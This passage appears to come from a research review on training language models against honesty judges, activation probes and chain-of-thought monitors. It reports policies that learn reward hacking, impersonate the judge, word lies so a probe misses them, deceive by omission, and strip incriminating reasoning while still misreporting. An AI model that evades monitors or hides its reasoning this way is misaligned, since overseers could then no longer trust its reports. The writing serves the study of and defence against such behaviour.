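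GPT-4.1 made the same mistake as a judge on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark. It chose this policy's answers over those of the baseline model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the time. So the table above separates failures that the gold judge detected from failures that it shared, and doesn't show which judges held up. The invented usage policy was also a false statement, although nobody tested whether the trained policy took it to be false.

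Zhou found similar spreading in maths. A model answered GSM8K problems, judged its own answers, and was then trained with DPO to prefer the ones it had accepted. After two rounds, the share of answers that passed had risen from 0.716 to 0.938, averaged over three runs on 1,319 problems, while true accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. When training instead rewarded matching the correct answer, the pass rate did not inflate and accuracy rose by about three points, so the judge's verdicts caused the inflation.

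Zhou then had other models judge the wrong answers from the first of the three runs. They had played no part in the training, yet they too accepted more of the wrong answers after it:

| Judge | Miss rate before training | Miss rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three accepting | 44% | 55% |

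Zhou deliberately created the conditions for the extreme 0.74 gap between pass rate and accuracy by making the policy answer in a format that left little room for reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. The gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so its maximum is smaller when the policy is more accurate. With normal reasoning, accuracy was 84% and the gap was only 8.6 points, although the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the pass rate stayed slightly below accuracy.

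In the coding experiment, Qwen3 235B's accuracy fell by 43% over the first three runs. The accuracy of three other judges on the same runs fell by 30% to 34%, although the policy had never trained against them. Training against one judge does not always affect others this much. Wang found that answers that got past Qwen 1.5B during training hardly ever got past Llama 3B unless they would have done so anyway, while answers that got past the larger Qwen judges got past Llama 3B more often. A second judge's approval is therefore weak evidence that a policy has not learned to evade the first.

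### Following a judge through training

Most of these studies compare a judge before and after. To follow one continuously, it helps to have a single number that covers both kinds of error. Accuracy is a poor choice when lies are rare, because a judge that never flags anything is 98% accurate if 2% of transcripts are lies. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, use the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. For an honesty judge with C caught lies, M missed lies, F false alarms and P honest transcripts that it lets pass,

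MCC = (C · P − F · M) / √((C + F)(C + M)(P + F)(P + M))

The value is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one whose flags have no relation to lying, and −1 for one that is always wrong. It doesn't depend on which class counts as positive, which avoids the confusion over the term "false positive".

The coding agent's judge has an MCC of 0.79 before training. In the evasion example, where the judge flags 4% of lies and 4% of honest transcripts, its MCC is 0.

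MCC depends on how common lies are, though less than accuracy does. If the agent lied in only 20 of 1,000 transcripts, and the judge's recall and false-alarm rate stayed as they were before training, MCC would drop from 0.79 to 0.45. If the agent stopped lying, the formula would divide by zero. When an honesty judge's MCC falls during training, the agent may be evading the judge or just lying less, so developers also need to look at recall, the false-alarm rate and the undetected lie rate.

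Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, define reward hacking as a decline in the judge's MCC over training. They trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed. It voted eight times on each solution, and the share of favourable votes was the reward. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results. The share of wrong answers fell from just over a third to about 27% at the policy's best point, so the change in error rate can't account for much of the decline in MCC up to then.

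In the ordinary set-up, MCC fell steadily. Reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the policy's solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or another participant, and by 60% nearly all did. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In the alternative, debate, the same model also trained as a critic that read each solution and argued that it was wrong. The judge then read both the solution and the critique, and the critic's reward was 1 minus the solver's. With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held near that level. The peak was 72.6% without a critic, and a policy trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

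Both set-ups used the same underlying judge, so no test of the judge by itself could have predicted the difference. However, debate training used a quarter of the other set-up's learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Some of the judge's extra stability over a given number of training steps may therefore come from the policy changing more slowly, although that would not obviously explain the higher peak.

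Debate also added a second policy role, the critic, that could exploit the judge. In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, until the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. They expect this kind of exploitation unless something restrains the players. They also discuss a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained debaters on easier maths problems and found that accuracy rose while exploitation of the judge got worse.

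When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fifty words, policies exploited it faster. When the solver could also answer the critic, the weakened judge's MCC started lower than the standard judge's with a critic alone, but it declined at about the same rate, and the policy's accuracy was nearly as high. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level, which is all a static test measures.

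Zhou also made a judge more robust by changing its procedure. When the model was asked to recompute the solution before judging it, it still missed 71.9% of the policy's wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the policy's, it missed only 1.2%. With this second procedure in the reward, the miss rate stayed at zero throughout self-play. The procedure works because the model can solve about 93% of these problems on its own. An honesty judge can similarly check the coding agent by running the tests before reading its report, but many claims have no such independent check.

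### How strongly the judge affects the reward

A judge can also stay accurate because its verdicts hardly influence the policy. Wong and colleagues varied the size of the penalty, the threshold for a flag, and whether the penalty was all-or-nothing or rose with the judge's score. They summarised each set-up by the average penalty as a share of the rest of the reward over the first 20 steps. Across judges and probes, a larger share was associated with fewer runs in which the policy ended up cheating (r = −0.65). When penalties were light or infrequent, the policy learned to cheat anyway and incurred the penalties, without first having to evade detection. A re-test in that situation could find the judge still accurate, even though it had not prevented the cheating.

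Heavy penalties caused a different problem. When a probe's penalty rose with its score and counted for twice as much as a correct solution, 40% of runs collapsed into useless answers that the probe did not flag. The evidence on text judges is more limited, because their scores were close together and their penalties never exceeded about 15% of the rest of the reward. Dropping flagged responses from training instead of penalising them did not help with text judges either.

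Results from the study's two other environments suggest that a low threshold can matter more than a good test score. In one, the policy gave medical advice and earned partial credit for agreeing with a patient's mistaken suggestion. At its original threshold, the Qwen3 235B judge caught only 14% of such answers on the static test but still reduced them somewhat in training. A lower threshold, a more capable judge and easier training problems brought the rate of these answers back to that of a policy trained without the loophole.

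In the other environment, the policy wrote short biographies and learned to invent facts because detail earned extra reward. These were false statements, though not necessarily lies. On the static test, the original judge was barely better than chance, with a recall of 29% and a false-alarm rate of 25%. It also had no effect on the inventions during training, so in this case the static test correctly predicted the failure. The lower threshold and more capable judge made the most difference here, and with them the rate of biographies containing invented facts fell by 86%.

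### Can a test predict how a judge will hold up?

Wang looked for a statistic that would predict the depth of exploitation better than AUC. He tested eight candidates, all available before training, on the first eight pairs of policy and judge. The best predictor was how steeply the chance that an answer was correct rose with the judge's raw score. Its correlation with the depth of exploitation had an absolute value of 0.95, compared with 0.76 for AUC. Wang committed to this choice in writing and then trained the smaller policy against three new judges: Llama 8B, OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B.

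The new statistic put two of the three pairs of judges in the right order, and AUC got all three right. A random ranking of three judges would get all three pairs right one time in six, so the test is inconclusive. The size of AUC's errors is more informative. Its prediction for Llama 8B was almost exact, but its prediction for OLMo 7B was off by the equivalent of about 12 percentage points of miss rate.

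The results seem to conflict, since Wang found AUC useful, while Wong and colleagues call accuracy before training a poor indicator of success. Much of the difference comes from how widely the judges' scores varied in each comparison. AUC runs from 0.68 to 0.89 across Wang's 12 pairs, and the correlation depends mainly on the pairs at the extremes. Among the four pairs with an AUC between 0.80 and 0.85, the correlation is +0.4, meaning judges with higher AUCs tended to hold up slightly worse, though four pairs are too few to draw a conclusion. Liu and colleagues compared judges whose agreement scores mostly lay within five points of each other, and over that range the scores did not predict which judges would hold up.

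In one result from Zhou, the strictest judge before training became the least strict afterward. Of three sizes of Qwen3, the 8B model had the lowest miss rate before training, at 44%, compared with 60% and 65% for the others. After training, its miss rate was 93%, compared with 89% for the others. But each model judged its own answers, so the policies differed along with the judges. The sample also had only 128 problems.

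Fine-tuned judges may need particular caution, and most developers of an honesty judge would probably want to fine-tune it. Wang limits the finding about AUC to judges used without fine-tuning, because *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that policies still exploited more accurate maths verifiers, especially fine-tuned ones.

Research on reward models, which usually learn to predict human preferences, gives a similarly mixed answer. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2025) trained policies with different reward models and had people compare the results, to find out which tests that don't require training a policy could predict those results. Some measures of accuracy on human preferences predicted them reasonably well. In maths, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) found that scores on a static benchmark correlated with the results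 of best-of-N sampling.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found only a weak positive relation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained on it. Policies trained on equally accurate reward models could perform quite differently. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) found that benchmarks predicted over-optimisation better when good and bad responses differed in little except correctness, and when each item compared several responses. For an honesty judge, the first condition would mean pairing each lie with an honest transcript that closely resembles it.

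A static test can therefore help a developer reject poor judges, but it is little help in choosing between judges with similar scores, and it doesn't predict the miss rate after training. A developer can come closer to the conditions the judge will face by training a policy against it or testing it on policies with planted weaknesses.

Even before training, a judge's score depends on which policy it is judging. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward model that works well for training one language model can work poorly for another, because it gives nearly the same reward to everything the second model writes. In Wang's data, all four judges that assessed both policies had a lower AUC on the larger one. Llama 3B's AUC was 0.762 on the smaller policy and 0.697 on the larger, and its miss rate before any training was 45% on the smaller and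 54% on the larger.

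## What happens when the judge is a lie detector that reads activations?

Cundy and Gleave used a probe, and the same set-up produced both honest and evasive policies. One policy deceived in 8% of its replies, while another deceived in 93% and got nearly all of its replies past the probe. The outcome depended on the probe's recall, the strength of the KL penalty, and how freely the policy could explore during training. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) later repeated the experiment with much larger models and under less convenient conditions.

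### How the experiment works

Cundy and Gleave's labelling scheme, SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detector), is meant to save money. In his talk, Cundy said that checking a single coding-agent transcript in detail could cost thousands of dollars, so a developer would like expert labellers to see only the suspicious ones.

The data come from DolusChat, a set of 65,000 synthetic conversations generated with frontier language models. Each conversation gives an AI assistant several facts and a user's question that relates to at least one of them, followed by a truthful reply and a deceptive one. In one example, the facts include a filtering fault that led an app to recommend unsuitable content to underage users, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful reply describes the fault, while the deceptive one denies any incident and mentions that usage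 has risen by 12%.

A reply counts as deceptive if it contradicts the context, whether or not the model believes it. This is looser than the strict definition of a lie, but the context contains the relevant fact, so an honest mistake is less likely than it was with the wrong maths answers.

The researchers set aside a small part of the probe's training data to choose its threshold. On Llama 8B, the main model in the study, the probe's AUC was 0.993. It caught about 68% of deceptive replies at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and about 91% at a rate of 1%. To catch more than 99%, it had to flag over 10% of honest replies.

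They then ran the probe over 90% of the conversations and simulated the labellers' choices with the rewards described earlier: 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a flagged lie. With these rewards, the simulated labellers would choose a flagged lie over the truth 12% of the time, although the paper gives 5%. One round of fine-tuning on the chosen replies produced the reference model for both the DPO and GRPO runs. Finally, GPT-4o classified each policy's replies to unseen questions as truthful or deceptive. It agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

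### When does lying pay?

If the probe's recall is r, a lie receives an average reward of −r + 2(1 − r) = 2 − 3r, and the truth receives 1. A policy that lies without regard to the probe therefore gains from lying only if recall is below one third.

This makes the scheme look efficient. Suppose that one reply in ten is a lie, and that the developer settles for a probe trained on only 300 lies, with 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. Cundy and Gleave's formula then gives 18,000 expert labels for 120,000 replies, including the labels needed to train the probe. Checking 18,000 replies at random would catch 15% of the lies, and the average reward for a lie would be 1.55. Using the probe to select replies for the experts raises the share of lies caught to 80% and lowers the average reward to −0.4.

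The calculation breaks down once the policy learns which lies get through. Those lies earn 2 each at any recall below 100%.

### Recall and exploration

Policies trained with GRPO did learn which lies the detector missed when its recall was too low. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), a summary of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the policies lied in less than 25% of their replies when recall was above 80%, and in more than 85% when it was between 60% and 70%. Cundy and Gleave place this abrupt change at about 75% recall in one passage and about 60% in another, so its exact position is uncertain.

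At 60% to 70% recall, the average lie in the dataset earned a reward between 0.2 and −0.1, far less than the truth. The policies could not have gained from lying indiscriminately, so they must have been telling the kinds of lies the probe misses. The detection rates confirm this, since each policy's lies hardly ever triggered the probe at the threshold used in that policy's training.

DPO policies lied less than GRPO policies, though both had the same labels to learn from. Their deception rate stayed under 25% at realistic levels of recall and never exceeded 65%, even when the probe caught only about a third of lies. Cundy and Gleave's explanation is that a DPO policy cannot try out its own replies during training, so it can learn how often labellers prefer lies but has trouble learning which lies they prefer.

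The numbers fit this explanation fairly well. At 82% recall, the simulated labellers preferred the lie in about 23% of pairs, and the DPO policy lied in 15% of its replies. The original Llama model lied in 22%, often because the context pressured the assistant to lie or the lie was trivial. A rate "under 25%" may therefore mean only that training did no harm. The GRPO policy lied in 8% of its replies, a clear improvement on the original.

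All these levels of recall came from the same kind of probe with different thresholds. A developer can get higher recall, which is safer, by lowering the threshold and accepting more false alarms. In this dataset, going from 68% to 91% recall adds only about nine false alarms per 1,000 honest replies.

### The KL penalty

At about 68% recall, the strength of the KL penalty, β, could determine the outcome by itself. *Avoiding AI Deception* reports that the deception rate dropped from a peak of 95% to as little as 25% as β rose from 0 to 0.5. With β below 0.05, about 90% of replies were undetected lies. At β = 0.001, every reply followed a single template with a few words changed to suit the question, so anyone reading a handful would have noticed a problem. At the default of 0.1, the replies were varied and fluent.

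At about 91% recall, β had much less effect. With DPO at a similar recall, β had no significant effect, and the deception rate stayed below 10% even when β was very small.

Hollinsworth and colleagues later tested how much the reference model's honesty matters. They compared two predictors of a policy's undetected lies, the reference model's own rate of undetected lies and the reward model's tendency to score such lies above honest replies. The two had similar-sized effects in most of their 14 sets of runs, although some sets were too small to reveal a difference.

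Reward models explain part of the abrupt change in GRPO policies too. Cundy and Gleave trained a reward model on the true rewards. As the probe's recall fell from 88% to 70%, the share of undetected lies to which this model gave the correct reward rose from about 35% to about 55%, and the policy's deception rate jumped from about 25% to about 90%. They doubt that the reward model's improvement can account for the whole jump. However, a small improvement could have a large effect if it moves undetected lies from below honest replies to above them in the reward model's ranking.

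### Scores after training

A probe's score contains more information than its verdict. Cundy and Gleave compared the scores of three trained policies with the scores of the dataset's own honest and deceptive replies to the same 100 prompts:

| Policy | Recall during labelling | Deceptive replies | Scores compared with the dataset's honest replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% | Very similar |
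| GRPO | 57% | 93% | Many much higher, but almost all below the threshold |
| DPO | 82% | 15% | Clearly higher |

The second policy's lies scored below the probe's threshold but still tended to score higher than honest replies. A developer could catch many of them by lowering the threshold, but this would also cause more false alarms.

It is hard to say how many more, because the honest replies in the comparison came from the dataset, and the policy's own honest replies may score differently. The DPO policy's scores also rose, even though it was truthful 85% of the time, and Cundy and Gleave warn that a lower threshold would wrongly flag many of its replies. Part of the increase may therefore come from training changing the policy's writing style rather than from lying. To choose a new threshold, a developer would need labelled honest and deceptive replies from the trained policy, but only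 about seven in 100 of the deceptive policy's replies were honest.

### Reading the original model's activations

Cundy and Gleave scored a trained policy's replies by running the text through a copy of Llama from before that training and applying the probe to the copy's activations. A probe used this way behaves much like a judge that reads text. The same words in the same conversation always get the same score, so the policy can lower its score only by changing what it writes.

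Training also gave the policy no incentive to alter its activations, because the reward model scored only the text of its replies. The experiment therefore shows that a policy can word its lies so that a probe misses them, but not what a policy would do if its reward depended on its activations. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models trained directly against activation monitors learned to evade them while behaving as before.

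A developer monitoring a deployed policy would probably want to read that policy's own activations, which training has changed. Cundy and Gleave plot such scores for the three policies in the table but give no error rates. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained new probes on the activations of trained policies with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The undetected lie rates matched those from the original model's activations to within the variation between runs, so the choice of activations had not made the published results look better than they were. But because the new probes learned from fresh labelled activations, this result doesn't show how well the old probe would work if a developer applied it to the trained policy without retraining it.

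### Larger models

Hollinsworth and colleagues used five Llama models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, and six Qwen models, with up to 32 billion. They trained policies with a variant of GRPO and continually adjusted β to keep the KL divergence near 0.15, so that models of different sizes could move equally far from their reference models.

When the probe had 99% recall, the undetected lie rate fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. This downward trend was robust at recall of 80% or more, even without the largest model, for which the researchers had the resources for only one run per setting. For Qwen, the trend was clear only at recall of 90% or more. The researchers counted a lie as undetected if its score was below 0.999, regardless of the labelling threshold. At 99% recall the labelling threshold was presumably much lower, so the probe would have missed a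 smaller share of lies at that setting than the rates reported here.

Larger models did better, which was not obvious beforehand. Their probes are more accurate, but larger reward models also learn faster which lies go undetected. At recall of 80% or less, larger reward models showed a stronger preference for undetected lies, though there was no significant trend with size at higher recall. Hollinsworth and colleagues conclude that the greater honesty of the larger reference models offset this preference.

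That explanation also makes the trend weaker evidence for the scheme. Before this training, the smallest models gave deceptive replies about 80% of the time and the largest less than 20%. The small models also tended to make up details that were not in the context, so they may have been confused rather than lying. Some of the fall from 34% to 14% is therefore due to larger models making fewer mistakes. The results do show that the scheme did not get worse with scale, which had been a serious possibility.

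Deception also rose more gradually as recall fell than in the 2025 experiments. The researchers think this is most likely because they handled the KL penalty differently and trained the reward model for half as long. Developers should therefore not treat 75% recall as a general safety limit.

### Lies that the labeller missed

Hollinsworth and colleagues also found a problem with the labels used to measure deception. Cundy and Gleave's prompt allowed GPT-4o only two answers, truthful or deceptive. Under the newer prompt, GPT-4o can also answer "ambiguous" and must count misleading omissions as deception. The researchers used both prompts to label 200 replies from the original Llama 8B and 200 from a policy trained at 70% recall. A person who could not see either label then judged the replies that had received different labels.

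| | Deceptive, older prompt | Deceptive, newer prompt | Disagreements | Deceptive according to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.5% | 30.0% | 27 | 9 |
| Trained policy | 57.5% | 74.0% | 33 | 28 |

In all 33 disagreements over the trained policy's replies, only the newer prompt flagged the reply as deceptive. If both prompts were right whenever they agreed, the older one missed about a fifth of the deceptive replies (28 of 143). Training had moved the policy towards partial disclosure, euphemism and changing the subject. For example, when a museum curator asked whether the collection was ready for a gala, the reply left out that a prized vase was probably counterfeit.

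Some of these replies would mislead the user without stating anything false, so they are not lies in the strict sense. The 2025 study used the older prompt, so it may have understated how deceptive its worst policies were. Although GPT-4o had no part in the reward, its labels became less reliable on the trained policy because the policy had changed how it deceived.

### When the probe's training data don't match

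High recall is cheap only if the probe's training data resemble the replies it will judge. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on two other datasets and applied them to DolusChat. MASK contains 1,000 examples in which the instructions put varying pressure on a model to deceive, and TrueFalseFacts contains 612 simple factual statements. The transferred probes led to about as many undetected lies as the original one, particularly at high recall, but they raised many more false alarms. Hollinsworth and colleagues give these rates at 90% recall:

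| Probe's training data | False alarms, Llama | False alarms, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 43% to 67% |
| TrueFalseFacts | 14% | Not reported |

The comparison holds recall at 90%, so a weaker probe needs a lower threshold and flags more honest replies as lies. With the Qwen probes, experts would have to review around half of all honest replies, so the scheme would save little. The researchers could measure recall on DolusChat because it has labels. A developer without labels for the new task would not know the probe's recall there, and it could fall in the range where GRPO policies learned to lie.

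A similar problem arises within DolusChat, whose replies are off-policy because other models wrote them. To get replies closer to on-policy data, Hollinsworth and colleagues had the model in training write its own truthful and deceptive replies and used GPT-4o mini to check them. For Llama 8B, a probe trained on DolusChat's replies flagged more than half of the model's own truthful replies at high recall. For the 70-billion-parameter model, also training the probe on the model's own replies kept false alarms low up to about 90% recall. A developer may therefore need to replace a probe built from old transcripts before policy training starts.

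The researchers usually had to instruct an honest model to deceive before it gave deceptive replies. Their probes detected these instructed lies almost perfectly. They did little better than chance on the minority of lies that the model told without instruction, scoring the deceptive reply as more suspicious than a truthful reply to the same question between 53% and 72% of the time. At the threshold used, the probes flagged 9% of the uninstructed lies from the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those from the 70-billion-parameter model.

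Many of these replies were subtle, and several revealed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful reply did. Some may not be deceptive, so the low detection rates probably overstate the probes' weakness. But a policy in training also lies without being told to, and the probes' overall AUCs of 0.94 and 0.98 came mostly from lies that a model told on request.

### Doing without the expert labellers

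Cundy and Gleave also tried a variant, SOLiD-Defer, which gives every flagged reply a reward of −1 without expert review. In a dataset of 120,000 replies, half of them deceptive, a probe with 80% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate would save 48,600 expert labels. This variant is closer to an ordinary penalty from a judge, because a false alarm now lowers an honest reply's reward.

In the first experiments, it worked about as well as the full scheme up to 90% recall, but at 95% one policy lied much more often. Cundy and Gleave suggested that the false alarms had given the reward model extra information about how the probe worked. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not see this effect. At 90% recall or more, their policies had undetected lie rates of roughly 10% to 20%, similar to those under the full scheme, even with a transferred probe that wrongly flagged about half of honest replies. They suggest,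 but did not test, that plainly honest replies may set off fewer false alarms than evasive ones, which would still push the policy towards honesty.

### Can such training be trusted to produce honesty?

Cundy and Gleave think the general suspicion of training against a monitor goes too far. They argue that such training can produce honest policies if developers use a probe with more than 90% recall on the relevant data, train off-policy, and apply a strong KL penalty towards an honest reference. They also advise developers to keep a separate monitor out of training, to check whether the policy has adapted to the one used for labelling.

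The evidence supports them within their set-up, but undetected lies still earn the highest reward, so the policy's honesty depends on the reward model or the policy failing to find those lies. Better reward models or longer exploration could remove that protection. Hollinsworth and colleagues' results suggest that it can persist through a large increase in model size when recall is high, at least while the KL divergence stays small. Their limit of 0.15 was twice the value reported for the final reinforcement learning run of Olmo 3, an open model, but they accept that very aggressive training may exceed it. Cundy and Gleave make the same point about reasoning models, whose developers use increasingly weak penalties.

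Both studies trained policies on DolusChat alone. Its lies contradict facts in the conversation, so a judge that read the whole text could spot most of them. A probe would be more useful where the truth is hidden from readers. The preference labels came from a fixed formula that depended only on whether a reply was deceptive and whether the probe had flagged it. Real labellers also care about how useful a reply is, and they usually compare replies that are both honest or both flawed. Every pair in these experiments contained one truthful reply and one deceptive one, which gave the reward model an unusually clear training signal about deception.

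Neither study trained a reasoning model. Hollinsworth and colleagues expect that long reasoning could make deception harder for a probe to detect, and a probe that reads only the last token of a reply may then be reading the wrong token.

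## What changes when the judge reads the policy's chain of thought?

A judge that reads the chain of thought may find evidence of what the policy believed. If the coding agent writes in its reasoning that three tests still fail, then tells the user that all tests pass, the judge has reason to think the agent knew the truth. The closing message alone can't supply that evidence. But if the developer penalizes the policy based on this evidence, the policy can avoid the penalty by leaving the admission out of its reasoning while still making the same false report.

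### Why reasoning text helps a judge

A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so on a hard problem it usually has to write down intermediate steps. A model working out how to mislead someone may write down that reasoning too. Most training also rewards only the final output, so the policy has no direct incentive to make its reasoning look innocent.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of an agent's behaviour, such as deception. Models that reasoned for longer tended to be easier to monitor. A smaller model reasoning at length could also match a larger one reasoning briefly and be easier to monitor, though it used more computation.

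*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists five conditions for chain-of-thought monitoring to work. The model must need written reasoning for complex tasks, the reasoning must be in readable language, and it must match the computation that produced the answer. The monitor must also recognise harmful behaviour in the reasoning, and must do better with the reasoning than with the model's actions alone. A developer can test the last condition by running the same judge with and without the reasoning. OpenAI says its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the agents behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, if the monitor had been running.

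These conditions can fail as models and training methods change, so Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call this kind of monitoring a "fragile opportunity" in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*.

### What a penalty on reasoning changes

Let c be the reasoning in a transcript and o the output, meaning the code and the closing message. If the judge scores only the reasoning, the reward is

R(c, o) = R_task(o) − λ · J(c)

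In the earlier example, a false report is rewarded with −0.8 if the judge catches it and 0.8 if the judge misses it, while an admission is rewarded with 0. If a policy's reasoning reveals that its report is false, the policy gains 0.8 by correcting the report and 1.6 by removing the evidence from its reasoning so that the judge misses the false report.

How much the penalty affects behaviour depends on how closely the reasoning and the output are linked. By the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, each pair has a probability proportional to

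π0(c, o) · exp(R_task(o)/β) · exp(−λ · J(c)/β)

Suppose that the starting policy's reasoning has no bearing on its output, so that π0(c, o) = π0(c) · π0(o). The expression then splits into two independent parts (∝ means "proportional to"):

reasoning: π*(c) ∝ π0(c) · exp(−λ · J(c)/β)

output: π*(o) ∝ π0(o) · exp(R_task(o)/β)

At one extreme, whether the policy lies does not depend on what it writes in its chain of thought, so the judge's score appears only in the part of the training objective for the reasoning. Training removes the incriminating text, and the policy lies exactly as often as it would have without a judge. At the other extreme, the policy cannot lie without first writing something incriminating, so every lie incurs the penalty, and a large enough penalty weight λ makes lying yield less reward than honesty.

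Real policies fall somewhere in between. Even if nine in ten lies follow incriminating reasoning, training favours the one that follows bland reasoning. Such lies could then become more common, as the missed lies did in the earlier worked example.

According to *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026), OpenAI found in March 2025 that penalising a policy for what a chain-of-thought monitor finds can remove the visible evidence of misbehaviour faster than the misbehaviour itself.

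### When the two rewards conflict

Rewarding or penalising reasoning does not always have this effect. *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict* (Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) classifies a reward on reasoning by how it relates to the reward on the outcome.

The reward for the output conflicts with the reward for the chain of thought if the highest-scoring output goes with reasoning that the developer penalises. This happens to the coding agent if its task grader accepts false reports. According to Zhou and Tao's summary of the results, a policy trained under such a conflict may keep the unwanted behaviour but stop mentioning it in its chain of thought.

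Two rewards are orthogonal if satisfying one makes it neither easier nor harder to satisfy the other. Rewarding the agent for reasoning in English is probably an example, and the reasoning should stay about as informative. Aligned rewards favour reasoning that leads to the rewarded output. If the task grader reruns the tests, a reward for listing every failure in the reasoning also helps the agent write an accurate report, so the reasoning should become more informative if it changes at all.

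A developer therefore can't tell from the judge alone whether a penalty conflicts with the task reward. Penalising reasoning that reveals a plan to misreport test results conflicts with a grader that accepts false reports, but not with one that reruns the tests, because then the plan earns no reward. Before training, the developer can check whether the task grader gives high scores to any dishonest outputs. If it does, penalising the reasoning behind those outputs is likely to train the policy to hide that reasoning.

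Training can change how well a policy does its task, and this alone might make its behaviour easier or harder to predict from its reasoning. *Reasoning Under Pressure* (MacDermott, Wei and colleagues, 2025) controlled for task accuracy and still found that an incentive to work against the monitor made the reasoning less monitorable.

### Uninformative reasoning without a penalty

Reasoning can become less informative even when the reward ignores it. The same model writes both the reasoning and the output, so training that changes one can change the other. Mitrani Hadida, Bhanji and colleagues (2026) found that policies can learn to obfuscate their reasoning when training supervises only their outputs, and that the obfuscation can carry over to tasks outside the training. A developer who penalises only false closing messages may therefore also make the reasoning less candid, even on tasks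 the judge never scored.

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, found uninformative reasoning after training that involved no monitor at all. They trained three open-weight models on three tasks, each with a reward that contradicted the instructions:

- The prompt set a word limit, and the reward paid only for answers that exceeded it.
- The prompt asked the model to compare two responses that people had liked equally, and the reward paid for preferring the one written by Google's Gemini over the one written by Anthropic's Claude.
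- The prompt asked for correct code, and the reward paid only for code that passed some of the tests and failed others.

They also trained a control version of each model on a reward that matched the instructions. After training, the models with the wrong reward produced the unwanted output 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for the controls. A language model monitor then read the prompt and the reasoning, but not the output. It flagged only 18% of the transcripts in which the trained model had gone against its instructions.

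On the first task, the reasoning was mostly about how to stay within the word limit, yet the answer could be three times as long as the limit. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". A stronger monitor did only slightly better than a weaker one. On the comparison task it did no better, because the reasoning rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response.

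An honesty judge would normally see the output too, and could have caught the overlong answers by counting words. The 18% therefore shows how little the reasoning would have helped such a judge, not how much the judge would miss. The rewards were also unusual because they directly contradicted the prompt. When the researchers removed this contradiction by dropping the word limit from the prompt, average monitorability stayed about as low, although it rose for one of the three models.

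In Yan and Hewitt's explanation, a model mostly reasons about its prompt, while training reinforces whatever output earns reward, whether or not the reasoning mentions it, so the model need not be hiding anything. They therefore had another language model infer the reward from a sample of scored outputs. In a new training run, they added the resulting description to some of the prompts and trained the model to produce the same reasoning without it. The share of bad transcripts that the monitor flagged rose from 18% to 85%, but the models still misbehaved 79% of the time, so the method did little to prevent the behaviour. It also led the monitor to flag some of the control models wrongly, mainly on the comparison task.

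Reinforcement learning can also make reasoning more monitorable. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) found that this sometimes happens in the early stages of training on answers that a program can verify. The gains depended heavily on the training data, especially its diversity and whether it included instruction-following tasks. A model could also improve at reasoning without becoming more transparent. OpenAI's earlier evaluation found no meaningful loss of monitorability from reinforcement learning at the frontier scale of the time. Because the evidence is mixed, a developer has to measure monitorability again for each trained policy.

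### Identical scores, different behaviour

Zhou and Tao show that when a developer includes a monitor in the reward, the monitor's score can fall to zero by the end of training whether the policy rarely cheats or cheats almost all the time.

Zhou and Tao trained Llama 8B on short Python problems, each with one visible test and two hidden tests. The reward depended only on the visible test and a small penalty for code length. The policy could cheat by writing code that returned the answer the visible test expected. Zhou and Tao counted a solution as cheating if it passed the visible test but failed at least one hidden test. They did not measure lying or ask the policy to report on its work.

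Two of their monitors measure how early the policy settles on its code. A hardcoded answer is available from the start, whereas a real solution should take some working out. The monitor called SCL, for self-commitment latency, cuts the reasoning off at five points. From each point, a frozen copy of the policy writes the code four times, and the monitor checks how often the result matches the code that the policy finally submitted. If c_j is the share of matches at cut j, and the weights w_j add up to 1, the score is

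ψ = Σ w_j · c_j

A score of 1 means the policy had already settled on its code at the earliest cut. The other monitor, Cut, saves computation by checking only one point, a quarter of the way through the reasoning.

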